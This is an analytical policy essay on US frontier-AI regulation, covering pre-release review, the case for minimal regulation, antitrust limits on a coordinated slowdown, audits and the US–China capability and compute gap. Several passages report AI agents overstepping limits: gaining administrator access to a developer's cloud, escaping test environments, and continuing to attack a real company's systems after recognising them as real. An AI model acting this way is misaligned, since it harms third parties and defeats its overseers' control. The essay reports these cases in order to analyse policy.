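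Access was also uneven. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and no power or water company was on the list. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, treats the private briefing of a few large banks as a case that calls for proper procedure. Smaller institutions benefit indirectly, since a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, but they gain much less where they run old or custom-built software that no partner is examining. The administration's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July, could in principle reach more of them.

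### Would companies wait anyway?

The best evidence against the fourth premise is that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos when no law required it to. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons.

Hassett gave a slightly different account three days after the announcement, saying Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". If officials had asked for the delay, the episode would show the value of government involvement, but if the company had already decided on it, the episode would show that at least one developer can restrain itself. Anthropic's announcement supports the second reading, because the company said there that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, though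 officials may also have asked for the delay.

One company's caution does not mean that others will be careful. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model early, while the harm from a cyberattack falls mainly on the bank or hospital attacked. A developer that waits may also lose customers to competitors. Anthropic itself warned that these capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

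In the summer, a week after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was pressing for US government approval to release its most powerful model. That suggests commercial urgency, but it also means the company was waiting for an answer. Its silence about the German website is harder to defend.

European law gives OpenAI and Anthropic some further reason to be careful. The European Commission was assessing their replies about the incidents in early December, and formal investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

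If companies cannot be relied on to wait, they cannot be relied on to volunteer for review either, and the oversight camp has not resolved this tension. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic faced criticism in September for not giving Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The fourth premise therefore leads to compulsory review, which Wiles appeared to reject in May. Voluntary review makes more sense if most companies would like to wait but fear that their rivals will not. A common review period then lets them all wait together, provided that nobody drops out.

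### Could China steal or copy the models?

Some officials worry more about China than about criminals. According to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, this is why Hegseth's camp wants "greater barriers".

There are two main ways to take a model. A thief can copy its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it without paying to develop it. Or a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation. Either would erode the US lead, which the minimal-regulation camp also wants to protect, so this version of the argument is useful in an administration that often talks about beating China.

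There is some evidence for both dangers. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three prominent Chinese companies of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also has access to the usage records.

Evidence shows that the leading companies' security against theft has been weaker than one would hope. In March a configuration error at Anthropic exposed thousands of unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026). Leaking a draft is much less serious than losing a model. The July incident is more worrying, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure, and a determined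 foreign intelligence service might be able to do the same. OpenAI has since tightened control over its weights.

But pre-release review does little to prevent distillation or the theft of weights. Distillation happens after release, through accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, and weights can be stolen months before a model is ready for review. Security standards for developers and checks on customers would address both problems more directly. The government could at least use review to identify which models most need guarding. The value of guarding them also depends on how soon Chinese companies could build similar models themselves. By July one of those companies, Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with leading US models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

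### Objections to the review itself

Even someone who accepts the four premises might doubt that the government can carry out the reviews. Mythos scored close to the maximum on existing benchmarks, so to test it, Anthropic's researchers spent weeks looking for unknown flaws in real software and hired professionals to check what they found. Government testers would need similar skills, and developers can presumably pay such people more.

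Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government has competent testers. The White House finished its testing framework in August, but CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they had revealed about the tests. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help companies train for it and attackers learn from it. But secrecy also leaves the public with no way to check the testers' competence.

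The National Security Agency's long experience of offensive hacking counts in the government's favour, and reviewers can examine a company's evidence without repeating all of its work. The companies' own testing has also had flaws.

A short review may also miss things. Anthropic missed the January incident when it searched 141,006 test runs, as Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* noted, even though the company had full access to its own records. Users may also find ways to get more out of a model after release. A leap in hacking ability as large as Mythos's would show up within days, but rare bad behaviour might not show up in a month, so a clean result should reassure officials much more about the first than the second.

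Review could also create a new target for theft, since every additional agency or partner with early access is another place where a spy could get in. Developers can reduce this risk by letting testers use a model remotely, as the Glasswing partners did, without handing over the weights. But testers often need a version with reduced safeguards to see what a model can do, and more testers means more test environments to seal properly. Anthropic's three July disclosures all involved an outside firm's test environment. This seems a serious objection to careless review, but not to review itself.

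The last objection is that the government is testing for too few risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the August framework measures hacking ability. Officials have also discussed biological weapons and loss of control, but the June order's definition of a covered model leaves both out.

Defenders of the narrow test can reasonably argue that hacking skill makes an uncontrolled agent more dangerous, since an agent that cannot break into other systems can do much less harm. Cyber tests also give clearer results than tests of a model's intentions, so they are a sensible place to start.

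Still, a model's hacking ability does not always predict its behaviour. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. In the January case, only 1% of the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but a test of hacking ability alone would have missed the difference between the model that stopped and the one that carried on.

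## What is the case for minimal regulation?

Opponents of new AI rules have at least five arguments and often combine them. In an exchange on X in August, David Sacks argued that a regulator would create delays, help China and concentrate power. But the arguments are separate, so someone could think that a review would do little harm in the race with China and still worry that it would shield Anthropic from start-ups. None of the five requires denying that the models are dangerous, although Sacks also plays down the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

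### Delay and China

Sacks calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He says it would create "long queues" and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China would not hold itself back in the same way (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026). Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026).

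This argument works only if the wait is long compared with the US lead, and if delaying one model's release also delays work on the next. The second condition is doubtful, because while the government tests a finished model, its developer can keep training a successor and use the finished model internally. The developer does lose a few weeks of sales and customer feedback, which help pay for and improve later models, but a 30-day review should still slow research by much less than 30 days.

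Long queues also seem avoidable, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas a DMV serves millions of drivers. A queue could still form if the government had too few competent testers. Improvised restrictions can also be worse than planned ones. Commerce took 18 days to withdraw the June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Partly because of that episode, the British government began assessing the effects of losing access to American models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. Foreign customers who doubt that they will keep their access have a reason to look elsewhere. Sacks could fairly count that as a drawback of government control, though it resulted from an export restriction rather than a pre-release review.

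Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. This is only a partial answer, because it shows that China regulates AI but not that its developers must wait for a test of hacking ability.

Sacks found new support for his view in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a strong model called Kimi K3. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights so that others could run it on their own computers. Reviewing American models does less good once criminals can download a comparable Chinese one. The head start a review gives defenders is then shorter but still useful, because a bank that repairs its software in that time is also safer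 from attackers with Chinese models. The China argument is therefore persuasive against long or unpredictable reviews, but much less so against a review limited to one month.

### Rules that go out of date

Scott Kupor objects that a regulator would have to "assume a static set of knowledge" about a technology that keeps changing. House Speaker Mike Johnson takes a similar view of legislation. He said he would recall the House to vote on AI "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress does not yet understand, Basu reported.

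Events in 2026 support the case for minimal regulation. The June order's review applies to models that a company is about to release, but the Hugging Face incident, disclosed seven weeks later, mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Congress had written the order's definitions into a statute, it would have had to pass another statute to cover such models.

The objection doesn't rule out all regulation, because Congress can put a rule's purpose into law and let an agency revise the tests. Agencies are often slow too, but they can change a test without waiting for Congress to vote. Slow lawmaking can also be a reason to regulate early, since waiting until the technology settles down could mean having no rules when they are needed. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while policy "moves very slowly", and called for the government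 to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

So Kupor has a good argument for a flexible regulator, and he may not object to one, since his task force could still give the job to existing agencies. The task force has 120 days to do its work, according to Curi. Sacks rejects any new agency. Accepting both men's arguments rules out detailed statutes and a dedicated body that could keep the rules current, which leaves existing laws and agencies.

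### Laws already on the books

Sacks thinks those laws, which he described to G20 ministers in September as a "thicket", are enough. According to Curi, a White House official told Reuters before that meeting that the United States would press member countries not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development.

The law Sacks emphasises most is product liability, which makes companies pay for harm that their defective products cause. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability has advantages over approval because it creates no queue and does not require officials to guess in advance which test matters.

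Sacks is right only if existing law covers the harm and changes a developer's behaviour before the harm occurs. That is plausible for ordinary wrongs, since the usual laws still apply to a company that uses AI to cheat its customers. It is less plausible for a large cyberattack. A victim would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the model was defective and that the criminal who misused it was not solely to blame. The damage could also exceed what the developer can pay.

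No federal law clearly entitles officials to see a model before release, or requires a company to tell them that its agents have escaped from a test. Commerce's June letter relied on existing powers, but on doubtful legal grounds. Kahn repeats a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, but adds that California's 2025 law on frontier AI has made this less true at state level. The administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws, which are part of the thicket that Sacks points to.

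Constantin presents Europe as having made the choice Sacks recommends, because from December 9, 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. But the EU can also fine developers under its AI Act. Governments can therefore combine liability with regulation, and Sacks still has to explain why the United States should rely on liability alone.

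### Protection for the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, often at the expense of smaller rivals. In October 2025, while he still worked in the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). These criticisms reflect his opposition to concentrated power over AI. In August 2025 he was reassured that "5 major American companies" were "vigorously competing on frontier models" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). A year later he wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

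Licensing could reduce that competition because a safety test may cost a small developer about as much as a large one. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only "deep-pocketed companies" could afford independent testing. The effect would be large only if testing were expensive relative to a frontier developer's other costs and the rules reached small companies. Neither seems likely if the rules cover only frontier models, which already cost enormous sums to train. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies while "advantaging" smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

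Kahn instead replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is weak because a health inspector does not have to approve each new dish.

The regulatory capture argument is strongest for developers who publish their models' weights. An exemption for small budgets might not cover a cheap model that turned out to be as capable as the leading ones. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a regulator would have good reason to be stricter with such a model before its release. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but it would be hard to write a test that allowed them and still blocked dangerous releases.

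The 2026 arrangements have so far brought Anthropic little benefit. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that, besides sending the June letter, the administration opposed the company's plan to give about 120 companies access to Mythos instead of roughly 50. Officials cited security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those companies and the government, which Anthropic denied. Rivals may have picked up some of the sales Anthropic lost. The clearest winners were the organisations that already had access, many of them very large, because they could repair their systems first. Developers that took part in government reviews may also have gained regular contact with officials and a way to reassure customers. Small developers were probably little affected, since the voluntary review covers only the most capable models.

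These costs do not rule out that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, because a company can suffer from one rule while lobbying for another that would help it. But its support for regulation, like OpenAI's, is only weak evidence of capture, because both a sincere company and a cynical one would support rules they could afford to follow. Cases where the two would behave differently are more useful evidence.

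One such case is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic asked for "major softening" of the bill, got it and still did not endorse the result, according to the blog post *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. This rules out only the crudest form of the charge, that Anthropic wanted the highest possible barriers, since it would then have preferred the tougher version. It might have acted the same way if it wanted mild rules close to its existing practice. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral source, but the restricted release of Mythos is a real example.

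Critics who want more regulation also have doubts about Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position.

The suspicion seems most justified where the companies ask for an exemption from antitrust law. An exemption could let the leading companies agree among themselves how fast to improve their products, whereas under a licensing system officials would decide what companies may release. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions at once (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*,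 2026). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to a headline in the legal news service Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the left-leaning Washington Monthly, also criticizes the request, calling it "a ruse".

Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Investors in start-ups generally benefit when start-ups face fewer rules. The May order might also have affected Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies. These interests are a reason to treat the three men's arguments as sceptically as Amodei's, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

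### Slowing down alone

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is for you to agree not to build it". Johnson likewise said the companies did not need Congress to slow down.

AI companies can restrain themselves to some extent. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and that in mid-August it was still holding back some of its largest training runs while it added safety controls. Such restraint helps directly when the danger comes from a company's own carelessness.

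It helps less when the danger comes from the race itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but any company that slows alone could lose. The table gives a simple version with two companies. Each cell shows the value of the outcome to company A, then to company B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

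| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a collective-action problem because both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together.

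There is some evidence that companies behave this way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In a July 2026 petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for a company to slow down alone.

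But the table assumes that each company would most like to race while its rival holds back. A company that sincerely feared disaster might not want that. If both 4s became 2s, slowing down would be the best response to a rival that slowed down, and racing would still be the best response to one that raced. Each company would then need only a reliable way to check what the other was doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes checking through outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee.

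The companies have to coordinate, which raises antitrust issues. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but rivals that agree to pause together run much more. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

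Even if a court weighed the benefits, Felstead doubts it would count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead also points out that an effective pause needs commitments, checks and penalties, which all help prove that an agreement exists. He thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though some risk would remain.

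On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. The AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says that the alleged agreement may have harmed paying subscribers. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. It cites Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The consumers may well lose, but they are asking for triple damages, which a company's lawyers would have to take into account.

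Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about rivals that were copying their models through distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. Official guidance might settle some of this. In February the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they later extended the comment period to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating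 whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

Sacks's advice therefore has a gap. He tells the companies to "agree", but also tells them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". If Miller is right, they may be able to do some of what Sacks suggests. If Felstead is right, the only legally safe course is for each company to slow down alone, and the table shows they have little reason to do that. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same danger threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, but voluntary restraint by American companies would not bind them either.

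### Audits, boards and securities law

Officials who want to avoid a regulator still want someone to check the companies. Kupor and others think outside audits and reports to company boards can do this because, as Curi puts it, the risks under securities law "rival traditional government oversight".

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts. Suppose an auditor tells a board that the company's test environments are not properly sealed, and the company then assures investors that its safety controls are sound. Shareholders could sue, regulators could investigate, and executives could not easily claim they didn't know. That gives executives a strong personal reason to fix the problem, without the government having to create an agency or approve any model.

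Audits are good at checking whether a company does what it says. An auditor can check whether staff seal test environments, guard model weights and tell directors about incidents. A careful auditor might have noticed the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. Because auditors can examine unreleased models, they could also cover cases like the Hugging Face incident.

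Outside auditors are much worse at finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for than at checking for known ones. Anthropic overlooked one of its own incidents when it searched its records in July, and an outsider with less time and access would probably have done no better. An auditor who visits once a year may also be reporting on models that the company has already replaced.

More basically, securities law protects only investors. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack has no claim under it unless it owns shares. Securities law also does not stop a company from releasing a model after honestly warning investors that it might cause a catastrophe. Companies without publicly traded shares generally disclose less and have fewer shareholders who might sue. Liability also creates a perverse incentive, because a company's lawyers may prefer a narrow audit to one that could produce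 a damaging report.

The auditor's independence matters too. Amodei has compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An auditor whom the company chooses and can dismiss is in a weaker position. Sacks has also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation organisation that Amodei named as an example. His criticism is awkward for the minimal-regulation camp, because its preferred substitute for regulation depends on outside auditors whom people can trust.

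Amodei now wants legislation to include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, so both he and Kupor would let outsiders examine the companies. But if an outsider found a serious danger and the company wanted to go ahead anyway, Amodei would let the government block the model, while Kupor would rely on the executives' fear of being sued.

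## How big is the US lead over China, and what would reviews cost it?

Whether reviews would help China, as Sacks warned, depends on how long the US lead is and how much a review would shorten it. In autumn 2026, most estimates put the best American models about six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though some earlier measurements put the gap closer to four months. A 30-day review would barely shorten that lead if the developer kept working on its next model during the review. But if every new training run had to wait 90 days, a six-month lead might disappear in little more than a year.

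Officials can mean several things by "the lead." The United States is months ahead in model capability and has several times as much computing power as China. In adoption, each country is strong in a different part of the market. Military use is hard to compare because neither government publishes much about it.

### Model capability

The most detailed government estimate of the US lead comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models.

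CAISI compared the models using item response theory, which gives each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4's capability score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

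On CAISI's published scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Commerce may like to report an American lead, but its estimate still seems more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and a developer cannot tune its model to a test it has never seen.

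The gap looked smaller two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. It matched an OpenAI model from December 2025 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. Going by release dates, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The hacking gap matters most for pre-release review because it suggests how long defenders have before attackers can download a similar model. However, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was much further ahead. On a test of building exploits for a web browser's code, it achieved 57% of the possible goals, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

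Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it probably the most capable Chinese model. But government testers found that it remained well behind the leading American systems, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. CNBC's view that Moonshot had largely caught up therefore looks too generous, at least for hacking. The Decoder also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

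Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight and closed models, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is a rough guide to the Chinese gap, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

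Even careful estimates in months depend on how researchers define the gap. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. Progress may have sped up in 2026, or the two methods may give different answers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that methods can differ because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. An analyst can compare it with the next American model above it, the one below it, or a smooth trend line, and each choice gives a different number of months.

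Some widely quoted figures use percentages, which make the lead look much smaller:

- The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7% in April.
- ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate for June by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year.
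- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gave a figure of about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

These numbers cannot all come from the same scale, since April's figure is lower than both of the later "records". They are also little help in estimating how long China would need to catch up, because a gap of three percentage points may take a week to close on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

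Recent expert estimates are closer to CAISI's. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated a lead of about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in *America and China*, written for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

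The real gap may also be larger than the measured one, because most of these comparisons use released models, and American companies have kept some of their strongest models internal or restricted. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but most publish their models' weights, so their public models are probably closer to their best.

### Computing power

The American advantage in computing power is far larger. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought.

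A study of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, shows how researchers arrive at such numbers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with satellite photographs of the site. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. They left out one zone with too little cooling for modern AI chips. For the rest, they inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

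They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running at Horinger. They converted these to "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site as about 81,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee.

The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The researchers found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects a further building to bring Horinger to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

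Huawei cannot easily close the gap by building more data centres, because it lacks chips to put in them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would roughly match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about a ninth as much computing power.

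But Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on a South China Morning Post story, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity, so Horinger is a more reasonable guide to what China can build for itself than to what its developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

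The US lead in capability is shorter than its advantage in computing power would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's next major model was only about six months behind. Chinese developers make up much of the difference through efficiency and talent, and perhaps by copying.

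### Adoption and military use

China's strength in adoption comes from models that anyone can download. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

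But counts of variants do not measure how much work people do with a model, or who earns money from it. Wang notes that American developers can make far more revenue, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at just $105 million. Chinese models are also not always cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4 cost less than a small OpenAI model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

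A 30-day review would probably have little effect on this competition, because a company that wants a cheap model it can run on its own computers is unlikely to buy a new American frontier model in its first month anyway.

There is little public evidence on military use of AI. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, said China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both defence and attack, but this does not show how far they have got. Parrack argues that the American advantage in computing power would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including military ones, though this is an estimate of potential. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also shows that a country's armed forces may not be able to use all of its excellent models.

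### What a review would cost

Suppose that each review lasts *d* days and that a company trains *n* generations of models a year.

If the company keeps developing its next model during the review, the review delays each public release by *d* days but does not delay the company's internal capability. The delays do not accumulate, so with 30-day reviews each model would reach the public 30 days later than it otherwise would have, however many models the company released. The June order's voluntary review works this way because it concerns release, not training.

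If the next training run has to wait for the review to end, the delays add up. With *n* model generations a year and a review of *d* days for each, the yearly loss is about *n* × *d* days. Three generations and 30-day reviews would lose about 90 days a year, or about half of a six-month lead.

This simple formula exaggerates the delay from long reviews, because a company that has to wait for each review completes fewer than three generations a year. At three a year, each generation takes about 122 days. A 90-day wait raises that to 212 days, so the company spends about 42% of the year waiting, or 155 days rather than the 270 the simple formula gives. The table shows both results. Its last column uses the corrected one and assumes that Chinese developers keep up their present pace.

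| Length of review or wait | Public delay if development continues | Yearly loss if training waits (*n* × *d*) | Corrected yearly loss | Time to use up a six-month lead if training waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 72 days | About 2½ years |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | 121 days | About 1½ years |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 155 days | About 14 months |

With a lead of only four months, the 90-day wait would use it up in about nine months.

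Amodei's November proposal falls between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow development itself, since AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. But it would apply only after a large jump in capability. If one model a year qualified, the US would lose at most 60 to 90 days a year, or a third to a half of a six-month lead. The loss should be smaller in practice, because companies could keep using their older models during the wait. If every generation counted as "much stronger", the loss would approach the figures in the table's 60-day and 90-day rows.

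### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a review adds its full length to the schedule, but developers already spend weeks testing a new model, and a government review could run at the same time. It also assumes that a company without reviews would never have to stop. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Reviews would make up some of the time they take if they prevented some of these setbacks, though a check just before release would come too late to prevent an accident during training.

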